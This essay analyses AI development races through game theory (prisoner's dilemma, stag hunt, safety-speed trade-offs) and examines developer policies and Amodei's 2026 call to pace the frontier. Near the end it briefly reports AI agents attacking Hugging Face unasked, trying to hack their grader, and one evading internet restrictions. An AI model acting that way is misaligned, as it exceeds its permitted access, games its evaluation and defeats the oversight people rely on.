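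Katzke and Futerman cite the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because inspections thorough enough to confirm compliance often reveal enough to threaten the inspected side's security. This problem would probably defeat a treaty on military AI in general, since the same systems have civilian and military uses. A superintelligence project should be easier to check, because with present methods it would need enormous data centres that satellites can see. Both pairs of researchers admit that this could change if developers learned to train such systems with less computing power or across many small sites.

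Some strategists would rely on threats instead. Under what Dan Hendrycks and colleagues call mutual assured AI malfunction, each state deters the others from building a superintelligence by threatening to sabotage or bomb their projects. This would lower T, the payoff for racing alone. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think the scheme might gain time, but they worry that a state could attack a data centre by mistake, and that algorithms would keep improving anyway.

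States could also punish each other by racing. RAND's researchers extend their model to a series of rounds, each with some chance that AGI arrives and ends the game. Suppose that both countries keep to the baseline until one accelerates, after which both accelerate for good. If income in the meantime is the same at either pace, a country that breaks the agreement gains a better chance of winning only in the round before its rival responds, but it incurs the full cost of a dangerous AGI sooner or later. Restraint therefore holds if

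c > (chance that AGI arrives in a round) × (0.5 − x)(A − B).

With c at 10 and the better chance of winning worth 24, a single decision is a prisoner's dilemma. Over many rounds, however, restraint holds as long as the chance of AGI arriving in any given round is below 42%. It also depends on how quickly violations are detected. If the chance is 10% a round, restraint holds when a violation stays hidden for five rounds, but not for six.

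This makes Aschenbrenner's fear of a breakout precise. If AI research suddenly accelerated, AGI would be more likely to arrive before anyone could respond, and an agreement that had held for years could collapse. An agreement is therefore easiest to keep while AGI still seems far off, which is also when governments feel the least need for one.

### What makes restraint easier or harder

An earlier paper treated the same problem as one between companies. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, written while all three were at OpenAI, define cooperation as keeping up an acceptable level of investment in safety. Companies that cooperate in this sense can still compete on everything else. The paper identifies five factors that favour cooperation:

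| Factor | What it changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | Each is more confident that the other will cooperate | Companies let outsiders see their safety work |
| Shared upside | Higher R | Customers pay more for safe products |
| Low exposure | Higher S | A careful company can still sell its product after falling behind |
| Low advantage | Lower T | A regulator fines companies that neglect safety |
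| Shared downside | Lower P | Courts make careless companies pay for accidents |

Drug companies also gain from being first, yet they don't usually compete by skipping safety tests. Askell and colleagues think this is because regulation, liability and customers already make unsafe products costly. They doubt that the same forces are strong enough in AI. Customers can't easily judge how safe a complex model is, regulators may not understand it either, and companies can move abroad. An industry can also regulate itself. American nuclear operators have done this more successfully than chemical companies, possibly because a government regulator backs their scheme.

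Close competition makes cooperation harder, because doing slightly less safety work may then decide who wins. OpenAI promised in 2018 that if a careful rival came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing and help that rival. The advantage of winning may be smaller than racers expect, because companies that enter late can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and because AI development may have no point at which one company has won.

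The five factors work better in some games than in others. More trust changes nothing in a prisoner's dilemma, and in chicken it makes matters worse, as Askell and colleagues acknowledge. A greater shared downside can also fail to produce joint restraint. Raising p₂ from 0.2 to 0.6 while p₁ stays at 0.1 lowers the payoff for a joint race from 20 to −40, but the resulting game is chicken, in which each developer hopes to race while the other holds back.

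### Racers who think the risk is small

The argument so far assumes that everyone in the race agrees about the danger. Abraham and colleagues build this assumption into their model and warn that the game changes if countries see the risks differently. Askell and colleagues expect such differences to make cooperation harder, because a cautious company has good reason to think that a less cautious one won't hold back in return.

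Holding back usually also delays the benefits of AI. Suppose that in the illustration this delay reduces the value of joint restraint to each developer from 50 to 40. A joint race is worth 50 − 150p₂, which is more than 40 if p₂ is below about 7%. A developer who puts p₂ at 2% values the joint race at 47 and prefers it to joint restraint, while one who puts p₂ at 20% values the race at only 20 and would much rather both held back.

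If both race, the outcome isn't collectively irrational, because the optimist prefers it to both stopping. The pessimist may truthfully say that it would stop if others did, but the optimist can't. If the risk really is 20%, the optimist is making a mistake, like the villagers who refused to pay for the dyke, but it isn't in a prisoner's dilemma.

Evidence about the danger could change the optimist's mind, but that might not stop the race. If both developers came to accept that the risk is 10% if one of them races and 20% if both do, each would still do better by racing, whatever the other did. Their disagreement would have become a prisoner's dilemma, which would be an improvement only because both would now want a binding agreement that the optimist would previously have refused to sign. A developer's willingness to sign an agreement covering every competitor is therefore a better test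 of whether it feels trapped than how often it says it is worried.

The argument also depends on what restraint means. In the RAND model it means developing AGI at a normal pace, while for Katzke and Futerman it means that nobody builds a superintelligence. A developer might prefer a careful project to a rushed one, but a rushed one to none at all. It would be trapped if the alternative to the race were a normal pace, but not if the alternative were to build nothing. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* also allows for both sides preferring a joint race to a permanent halt. If the payoffs are 100 for winning, only −20 for losing and −900 for a catastrophe, they prefer the race as long as they put the risk of catastrophe below about 4%.

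### Risks that fall on other people

A developer can also be content to race because others would bear most of the damage from an accident. Askell and colleagues note that a company can lose no more than it can pay, so it has little reason to worry about damage beyond that. Many of the people at risk are not its customers. For example, a court may buy software that predicts who will reoffend, but the software's errors harm the defendants.

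Suppose again that waiting lowers each developer's payoff from 50 to 40, and that a joint race has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe. If a catastrophe would lose each developer 100, the race is worth 35 to them and they prefer to wait. If bankruptcy limits each developer's loss to 10, the race is worth 44 and they prefer to race. They agree with everyone else about the risk, and no rival is forcing them to take it. The race is then an externality, and the developers are not trapped, just as the diners were not trapped when a stranger paid their bill.

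Shifting the damage onto the public can also create a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the risk is 30% if one developer races and 40% if both do, and developers lose nothing by waiting. If each would lose 100 in a disaster, they are in a stag hunt. If each would lose only 10, the payoffs become T = 67, R = 50, P = 26 and S = −3, which is a prisoner's dilemma. Both developers would then race and end up worse off than if both had held back, and the public would be even worse off.

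Even if a catastrophe would kill everyone, including the developers, a selfish developer would count only its own death and those of people it cared about. It could weigh those deaths against wealth, fame or a longer life that the rest of the public would not share. The same is true of governments. Abraham and colleagues mention that one country may be better than another at shifting the risks of AGI onto others.

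Askell and colleagues believed that many AI companies would prefer a level of risk closer to what is best for society. If so, the companies share the public's interest in escaping the race, and treating them as purely selfish may encourage them to behave that way. But the three researchers worked for one of those companies, and a company that preferred the race would also have reason to describe itself as trapped. An agreement among developers would not reduce risks that they are happy to impose, so the people who bear those risks would need rules that apply before anyone builds or releases a system.

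## Models of AI races, and a laboratory test

A developer in an AI race chooses how long to test a new system, from an afternoon to a year, as well as whether to race at all. Less testing saves time but adds some danger. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a short mathematical model of this trade-off, and later papers that model AI races still build on it or dispute it.

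### Safety that costs speed

In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. Each team chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score wins. Only the winner's level of safety then matters. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

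The larger μ is, the more ability matters compared with haste. If μ is 4, a team that drops all its precautions makes up only a quarter of the gap between the weakest possible team and the strongest. If μ is 0.5, dropping all precautions outweighs any difference in ability.

A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI works. Armstrong and colleagues call e the enmity between the teams. At e = 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

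Suppose that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the truth in 2013, because AI researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. All the teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. To find s, consider a team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε:

1. The cut changes the winner only if the team would otherwise have lost to its best rival by less than ε. The probability of this is ε/μ, however many rivals there are.
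2. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, because the winner's AI works with probability s either way, and the team then gets 1 instead of 1 − e. The cut therefore gains the team εse/μ.
3. If the team would have won anyway, which has probability 1/n, the cut makes its AI more likely to cause a disaster by ε. This costs the team ε/n.

Teams keep cutting until the gain equals the loss, which happens when se/μ = 1/n. Since safety can't exceed 1, the equilibrium is

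s = min(1, μ/(ne)).

This matches the formula in the paper. With μ = 1 and e = 1, teams choose s = 0.5 when there are two of them and s = 0.2 when there are five, so the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 80%.

The result is collectively irrational. If two such teams both chose complete safety, each would still win half the time and get 0.5 on average. In equilibrium, each gets 0.25. Neither improves its chance of winning, because both hurry equally.

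But a team's best level of safety depends on its rival's, so neither team has a dominant option and the race is not a prisoner's dilemma. Against a rival at complete safety, a team does best with s at about 0.82. The best reply to 0.82 is 0.70, the best reply to 0.70 is 0.62, and the replies keep falling towards 0.5. Armstrong and colleagues call this a ratchet and expect it in any race that lasts long enough for teams to react to each other.

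Under the formula, halving either the enmity or the number of teams doubles safety, unless safety is already complete. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that rivals share discoveries or merge, and that researchers favour kinds of AI for which rushing brings little advantage.

### What the teams know

If each team knows its own capability, x, but not its rivals', it chooses a safety level of s = x/(ne − e + 1), or complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. Weak teams therefore take the biggest risks. They would rarely win without cutting safety, so cutting it rarely loses them a success they would otherwise have had.

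If everyone knows every team's capability, only the gap Δ between the two strongest teams matters. When the leader chooses safety s, the second team can overtake only by choosing safety below s − Δ. Winning is therefore worth at most s − Δ to the second team, while letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The two values are equal at s = Δ/e, the highest safety the leader can choose without tempting the second team to overtake. If the leader is 0.2 ahead of a bitter enemy (e = 1), it chooses s = 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%.

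The table applies the paper's formulas to two teams.

| μ | e | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 4 | 1 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In every row, the race is safest when teams know neither capability. When μ is 2 or 4, these teams choose complete safety, because cutting safety is unlikely to change who wins. If they know both capabilities, close races become dangerous, while uneven races can't become safer because they were already completely safe. The last row is an example of low enmity and low μ, where it is safer for teams to know both capabilities than only their own.

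Adding teams usually raises the chance of disaster, but not always. When each team knows only its own capability, with μ = 5 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance from 3% to 1.3%. This is because only weak teams take risks in this case, and the most capable of five teams is rarely weak.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty Information and Risk in International Technology Races*, model states racing to use a dangerous military technology and reach a more favourable view of openness. When states learn each other's capabilities, they compete less if their capabilities are far apart, but cut safety drastically if they are close. Overall, the race is less risky when capabilities are public than when each state knows only its own, unless a small lead makes victory very likely. In Armstrong and colleagues' race, the highest score always wins, however small the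 lead, which helps to explain why knowledge does so much harm in it.

### When safety research doesn't help

Better knowledge of how to make AI safe protects people only if developers wait for it. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models when states will use a technology before learning how to minimise its risks. In the model, the danger comes from a state that uses the technology before catching up with the leader, which it does only if it is very capable and the two are bitter enemies.

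Even knowledge that arrives in time can fail to make a race safer, because racers may use it to go faster. In a slightly changed version of Armstrong and colleagues' model, a discovery makes every AI less dangerous, so that the winner causes a disaster with probability h(1 − s) instead of 1 − s. Each precaution now prevents less harm but slows a team as much as before, so teams take fewer precautions. The table shows the equilibrium for two teams that know nothing about their capabilities, with μ = 1 and e = 1.

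| h | Safety each team chooses | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.8 | 0.25 | 60% |
| 0.67 | 0 | 67% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.25 | 0 | 25% |

The discovery makes the race safer only if it removes more than half of the danger. A discovery that made precautions quicker would help more. If it halved the amount that complete safety slows a team down, the effect would be the same as doubling μ, and both teams would choose complete safety.

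### When a disaster is worse than losing

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a disaster is never worse for a team than a hated rival's success. Suppose instead that a disaster is worth −D to every team. Cutting safety then puts 1 + D at risk instead of 1. The advantage of winning over losing is still s × e, because a disaster hurts a team just as much whoever causes it. Equilibrium safety is therefore 1 + D times as high as before, up to the limit of 1. With D = 1, the two bitter enemies choose complete safety instead of 0.5, and five teams choose 0.4 instead of 0.2.

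*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) presents a model in which a disaster can be arbitrarily bad. The model has not yet been peer reviewed. In it, two states each choose to race towards superintelligence or to pause. Racing makes a state more likely to win, but a state that wins by racing has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI. Winning safely is worth 1, and seeing the other state win safely is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. If control is lost, both states suffer a harm of C. Uncertainty about the technology is represented by σ. The larger σ is, the less a lead or extra speed affects who wins.

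For two equally capable states, pausing is the better reply to a rival that pauses if

C > (W/0.3) × (1 − exp(−0.15/σ)) − 1,

and the better reply to a rival that races if

C > (0.85W/0.3) × (exp(0.15/σ) − 1) − 1.

| W | σ | Racing is dominant if C is below | Pausing is dominant if C is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

When C is below the lower threshold, the two states are in a prisoner's dilemma. Between the thresholds, they are in a stag hunt. Above the upper threshold, each state pauses out of self-interest, whatever it expects the other to do. A smaller prize or more uncertainty about the technology makes a pause easier.

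If one state is ahead, the race can also produce what Roussel and colleagues call subversion. Suppose W is 1, σ is 0.1, and the leader would win 88% of the time if both paused. If only the leader pauses, the other state's chance of winning rises from 12% to 38%. With C = 2, the leader does best by pausing whatever the other state does, and the other state does best by racing. Trust wouldn't solve this, because the state that is behind would race even if it were certain the leader would pause.

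Roussel and colleagues argue that self-interest may soon favour a moratorium, because C, how bad a government thinks losing control would be, is rising. As evidence, they cite open letters, opinion polls and the creation of government institutes for AI safety. But polls about extinction mostly measure how likely people think a disaster is, not how bad they think it would be, and the model fixes the likelihood at 15%.

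The model's weakest assumption is that when both states pause, one of them still ends up with a safe superintelligence and neither loses anything from the delay. Such a pause is closer to a careful race than to a moratorium. If a joint pause were worth 0.2 to each state instead of 0.5, the lower threshold in the first row would rise from 1.6 to 4.0.

Shared danger also determines whether cooperation is possible in Root's model of the United States and China. The model begins as a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but each country does better by sabotaging the other. Root then adds the powerful new weapons that AGI might make possible, repeated play, and the option of striking first. Each addition strengthens the incentive to compete. Cooperation becomes possible only when he includes the accumulating risks of misuse, of AI that doesn't share its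 makers' aims, and of the technology spreading. This result assumes that both governments count those risks as their own losses, which is the model's most doubtful assumption if leaders expect the damage to fall elsewhere or after they leave office.

### Slowing down without an agreement

After Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for slower AI development in September 2026, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) asked whether profit-seeking firms could slow down without a government forcing them to. Their paper, *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, models two firms that each choose their speed at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (a race). Safety research advances at a fixed speed g, which is less than 1. There is no danger as long as neither firm is ahead of safety research. Once either firm gets ahead, a disaster could happen at any time and permanently end both firms' profits.

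Until then, a firm's profit grows with its own capability at a rate α and shrinks with its rival's at a lower rate β. Fudenberg and Koh compare racing with "pacing", in which both firms keep level with safety research. If λ is the yearly risk of disaster whenever a firm is ahead of safety research, there are three possibilities:

- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race and can't sustain pacing.
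- If λ is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- If λ is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and an unconditional race is not.

Suppose that a firm at full speed adds 20% a year to its own profit and takes 10% a year from its rival's, and that safety research moves at half speed. The two thresholds are then 5% and 10% a year. Suppose also that the firms discount future profits by 20% a year.

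With a yearly risk of 3%, racing is worth 7.7 years of current profit to each firm and pacing is worth 6.7. Both firms prefer to race, so they are not in a paradoxical interaction, even if the race alarms everyone else. With a risk of 7%, racing is worth only 5.9 years, so both would rather pace. They could still race because the game is a stag hunt. If only one firm slows down, it gets a brief period of safety but loses its lead. But firms that start level with safety research can sustain pacing whenever pacing is worth at least as much to each as racing, for instance by threatening to race forever if the other speeds up.

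Faster safety research lowers both thresholds. In the example, raising its speed from 0.5 to 0.8 of full speed lowers them to 2% and 4%. But if the danger grows steadily as firms get further ahead of safety research, racing can remain an equilibrium even when that research advances almost as fast as the firms can.

Firms also use new models internally before they release them. Fudenberg and Koh find that pacing is harder to sustain when rivals can't see these models, because a firm can build a lead before anyone reacts. In the example, for pacing to survive, rivals have to find out within about 3.2 years if the risk is 7%, and within about eight months if it is 5.5%. Fudenberg and Koh therefore see a use for outside evaluators who work inside AI companies and report on their progress. Their calculation assumes that a model poses no danger until its release, which leaves out accidents inside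 the laboratory.

The weakest assumption is that both firms know exactly how far they can safely go. If one firm estimated a higher limit than the other, it could believe it was pacing while its rival thought it was racing and raced in response. In this model, the firms also can't affect the speed of safety research, although in practice they do much of that research themselves.

### Why the models disagree

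The table compares the three models for which the equilibria above are worked out.

| | Armstrong and colleagues | Roussel and colleagues | Fudenberg and Koh |
|---|---|---|---|
| What winning brings | The whole race | The whole race, with some benefit for the loser if W is below 1 | Higher profits, but no final victory |
| Worst result for a racer | A disaster no worse than a hated rival's success | A disaster of any severity | The end of its profits |
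| What each side knows | Nothing, its own capability, or everyone's | Who is ahead and by how much | The rival's capability, perhaps after a delay |
| How often they choose | Once | Once | At every moment |

The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can cooperate partly because neither ever wins outright. If the first firm to reach a certain capability could shut the other out, as in a race for a decisive patent, the threat of a later race would not deter either firm from racing now. People who expect superintelligence to bring permanent dominance therefore have less reason to rely on the result than people who expect companies to remain rivals.

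In all three models, both sides face the risk of a disaster, but none of the models counts the losses of people outside the race. Fudenberg and Koh point out that firms would find it easier to slow down if they also cared about society's losses. The public would probably want the firms in the example to slow down at a yearly risk well below the firms' own threshold of 5%.

Openness is dangerous in Armstrong and colleagues' model but helpful in Fudenberg and Koh's because the racers can respond to information in different ways. Armstrong and colleagues' teams choose only once, so a team that learns its rival is close can respond only by cutting safety. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can keep adjusting their speed, so a firm can react when its rival pulls ahead, and the rival expects this and holds back. Publishing capabilities is therefore most useful early in a race, while racers still have time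 to respond.

More rounds don't guarantee restraint. Repetition makes competition worse in Root's model, although it could sustain a slower pace in Abraham and colleagues' model.

### A race in the laboratory

In all these models, racers calculate correctly. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in such a race. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. Each played a company competing against one other participant.

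In every round, each player chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. If both chose Safe, each earned 1 point, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever went furthest won 100 points, worth £2, and the players split the prize if they tied.

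A winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The risk was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. For a race of nine rounds, the average length under these rules, the expected points per player are:

| Maximum risk | Both always choose Safe | Both always choose Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 |
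| 60% | 59 | 27 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 |

An all-out race was therefore collectively irrational in the 60% and 90% groups but slightly better than joint safety in the 10% group.

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They also expected people's general willingness to gamble, which they measured beforehand, to predict their choices. The results supported neither prediction. From the second round on, participants in both groups chose Unsafe 56% of the time.

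The maximum may have made so little difference because the rules gave players a strong reason to choose Unsafe once but little reason to choose it every round. Against a rival who always chooses Safe, a single Unsafe choice in nine rounds is enough to win the whole prize. Even in the 90% group, that choice carries a risk of only 10% and is worth about 99 points on average, compared with 59 for staying safe throughout.

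Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10% group after seeing the first results. Its members chose Unsafe 64% of the time, a small to moderate difference from the other groups (about a third of a standard deviation). But they took part later, and 69% of them were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group and 43% of the 90% group. The difference was no longer statistically significant after adjusting for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk.

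The findings in the paper's title and summary come from exploratory analyses, which the researchers chose after their predictions had failed. The clearest finding is that people tended to copy their rivals. The odds of choosing Unsafe were 1.8 to 2.4 times as high if the rival had just chosen it, which would raise a 50% chance to roughly 65–70%. Fernández Domingos and Han had planned a different statistical model in advance, which allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout. In that model, the odds were only 1.3 times as high, and the effect narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057).

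The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each step behind multiplied the odds of choosing Unsafe by about 1.3. This effect was barely significant in one analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another that left out players' first choices (p = 0.11). After a round in which the player had chosen Unsafe and the rival Safe, the estimated effect was slightly in the opposite direction. The researchers caution that these associations don't establish what caused the choices.

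In the experiment, unlike in the models, a setback also hurt only the winner who suffered it. A rival's Unsafe choices threatened a player's prize but never the player's safety. People copied those choices, but they might respond differently if a rival's recklessness could ruin both players.

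## What developers and governments have done

If AI developers are caught in a race that they would all rather avoid, we would expect them to say they would slow down if the others did, and to do so once they were sure the others would. We would also expect them to loosen their safeguards when rivals catch up, and rarely to hold back alone when that would hurt them significantly. If the race is a prisoner's dilemma and not a stag hunt, assurance that the others will slow down would have to come with penalties for developers that don't.

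But a developer may also race because it thinks the risk is small, wants to be the winner, or expects to profit while other people bear most of the danger. All of these explanations predict fast development, so speed isn't evidence for one over another. They differ in which limits a developer would accept if the limits applied to everyone, and in what it would give up even if no one else did.

| Why the developer races | Would it accept a limit that bound everyone? | What would it give up alone? |
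|---|---|---|
| It is trapped | Yes | Little that would put it behind |
| It thinks the risk is small | No, because everyone would lose the benefits of speed | Almost nothing |
| It wants to win | Only if the limit kept it in front | Nothing that threatened its lead |
| It profits while others bear the risk | Only if the limit raised its profits | Whatever would cost it more to keep |

### Promises that depend on rivals

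Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, explains its policy in much the same terms as the racing argument. Its Responsible Scaling Policy is a voluntary set of rules for managing catastrophic risks from AI. Earlier versions promised not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever other developers did. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect in February, dropped that unconditional promise and cited a "collective action problem". Anthropic argues that the danger to the world depends on all developers, and that if one paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the least careful would set the pace and the one that paused could no longer do useful safety research.

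Anthropic still lists measures it plans to take regardless of what its rivals do, such as maintaining its protections against people seeking help with chemical or biological weapons. But its promises to delay a model now depend on its rivals' actions.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is about to have one | To delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
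| All competitors with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument of that kind | To delay as needed until its own protections are at least as good as theirs overall |
| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at no greater cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

None of these promises covers a close rival with weak safeguards, which is the situation that makes a race dangerous. In a race between two evenly matched companies, neither has the clear lead that would trigger the promise in the first row. A player in a stag hunt would offer the promise in the second row, but it requires strong evidence about every competitor at the frontier. As with the hunters, that evidence is harder to get in a larger group.

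The new policy fits the prediction that developers loosen their commitments under competition, except that Anthropic acted early. The company wrote that the situation it feared had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for. It therefore gave up the promise based on what it expected other developers to do.

Anthropic had a reason besides competition to give up its old promise. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes another flaw in the old policy. If Anthropic declared that a model had reached a dangerous level of ability, it might have to adopt very expensive safeguards or even pause. Since Anthropic made that judgement itself, it had an incentive to avoid declaring it. This made the old promise weaker than it looked, so giving it up is weaker evidence of competitive pressure.

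The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, treats the revision as a matter of trust and asks how far the company broke its word. This matters to rivals too, because a promise can change how others behave only if they expect it to be kept when keeping it becomes difficult. Anthropic has kept the general approach, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, still has an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

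OpenAI had given itself a similar freedom in April 2025. Under its Preparedness Framework, a system with a "High" capability, such as significantly helping someone cause severe harm, needs adequate safeguards before release, and one with a "Critical" capability needs them during development as well. But OpenAI may adjust its requirements if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released such a system without comparable protections. It must then meet three conditions:

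- its own change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- it must announce the change publicly;
- its safeguards must remain more protective than the other developer's, and it must share information to support that claim.

The clause reflects a different problem from the fear of losing customers. Suppose a hundred people want help with a weapon and can choose between two AI systems. Nobody gets help if both refuse, but if only one refuses, all hundred can use the other, and the first system's safeguard achieves nothing. A developer that cared only about preventing harm might then reasonably spend its money on something else.

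Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism when OpenAI published it. The third condition limits how far standards can fall, because two developers who both followed it could not keep undercutting each other. But the least careful developer wouldn't have to follow it, and that developer's safeguards would determine how low the others could go. OpenAI would also judge for itself whether a change increased the overall risk. Still, the clause is evidence that OpenAI wants the freedom to lower its safeguards, and weaker evidence that it will lower them.

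### The call to slow down together

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive called for the whole industry to slow down. Amodei (2026) gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. AI systems had begun to speed up the development of their successors, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being asked to. The agents had also tried to hack the program grading them. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet. He linked the idea of pacing to *Pacing the Frontier*, a staff letter from July.

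By pacing, he means giving companies enough time to make their models safe and outsiders enough time to confirm it. He says explicitly that training would not stop. The plan has three parts:

1. Developers give outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee, so that they can check safety practices, report incidents and examine how models are trained.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes coordination difficult.
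3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the evaluators immediately and called on governments to require its competitors to do the same. Sam Altman said that OpenAI would adopt the evaluators too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Elon Musk also backed the essay, but said that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead keep new capabilities from the public. The race would then continue inside the laboratories, where rivals would find it harder to see.

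Amodei's proposal is close to what a developer trapped in a race should ask for. He writes that coordination would buy time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States’ lead in AI". A developer that slowed down alone would sacrifice its commercial advantage and perhaps the country's lead. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* quotes him as preferring regulation of all American frontier companies because it would also cover those unwilling to cooperate.

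When others proposed a pause in 2023, he thought it made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. By that account, he wasn't trapped then, since he preferred continued development to a joint pause, and the shared preference for slowing down is new.

The pledges on evaluators are also a much smaller commitment than a slowdown. Evaluators can make an agreement on speed easier to verify, but neither company pledged to keep to a particular speed. Altman's response is good evidence that developers will match a precaution that demands little of them, but not that they would match a demanding one.

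### The cartel objection

Critics see a commercial motive in the same proposal. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) argues that Anthropic would turn its restraint into a competitive advantage by having governments impose it on everyone else. The newspaper compares this to what the economist Bruce Yandle called "Bootleggers and Baptists", an alliance between people who want a ban on moral grounds and people who profit from it, but says that one man plays both roles here.

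Rules can favor large companies because some compliance costs don't depend on a company's size. If evaluation costs $20 million a year, that is 0.1% of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion, but half for one that takes in $40 million. A limit on progress could also protect the leader from being overtaken. The leader might then prefer joint restraint to a race even if AI posed no danger.

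The American Conservative predicts that Amodei's plan will have this effect on newcomers. It also questions the evaluators' independence, reporting that Anthropic has hired the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. That averages $200 million a year, which gives even an honest evaluator a reason to keep the client.

Coordination also raises a legal problem, because competitors who agree to release less, or to release later, resemble the petrol stations that agree on a high price. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an exemption from competition law a ruse and propose a different structure for safety talks.

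The cartel theory and the trap theory both predict that leading companies will ask for rules that bind everyone. But a company that wanted a cartel would prefer rules that weighed heavily on small competitors, whereas a trapped company would only need rules for those able to build dangerous systems. A footnote in Anthropic's policy fits the trap theory, since it recommends sparing smaller developers unnecessary burdens. However, a company that wanted a cartel could write the same footnote, so Anthropic's lobbying on actual bills would be better evidence.

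Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for a slower one. Amodei could sincerely fear disaster and also want Anthropic to stay ahead, and either motive would give him a reason to propose slowing down.

### What the statements are worth

By saying "the others force us to", a company presents a profitable choice as a necessity and blames its competitors, so a company that wanted to race would say it as readily as one that competition forced to race.

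To judge whether a company is trapped in a race or simply keen to win, it helps to look for commitments that an ambitious company would find painful. Suppose, using invented percentages, that we think the two are equally likely, and that 90% of trapped companies and 80% of ambitious ones would publicly call for a joint slowdown. Hearing a company make that call should raise our estimate that it is trapped from 50% to only 53%. If 60% of trapped companies but only 10% of ambitious ones would sign a binding limit that let their rivals catch up, a signature should raise the estimate from 50% to 86%.

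Karpf (2026) observes in his newsletter piece *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei is very worried, but not worried enough to delay selling Anthropic's shares to the public. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that Anthropic has confidentially submitted a draft filing for a share sale, and that Musk's company xAI has raised $20 billion for infrastructure and development.

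Delaying the fundraising would have been strong evidence of sincerity. Going ahead is weaker evidence against it than Karpf suggests, because a company trapped in a race also needs money to keep up with its rivals. Every explanation predicts fundraising, so it doesn't show which one is right.

### Pauses without an agreement

Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* argues that scientists may be able to restrain themselves, as they did after the 1975 Asilomar conference on DNA technology, but commercial rivals rarely do. It cites Boeing, which hid the limitations of its 737 Max under pressure to catch up with Airbus.

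In August and September 2026, though, two of the leading AI developers did stop some of their work without waiting for anyone else:

- On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.
- On 31 August, Anthropic reported that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.
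- After an agent evaded internet restrictions on 20 September, OpenAI said it would pause other training, testing and tool use with its most capable models until it was confident of additional safeguards.
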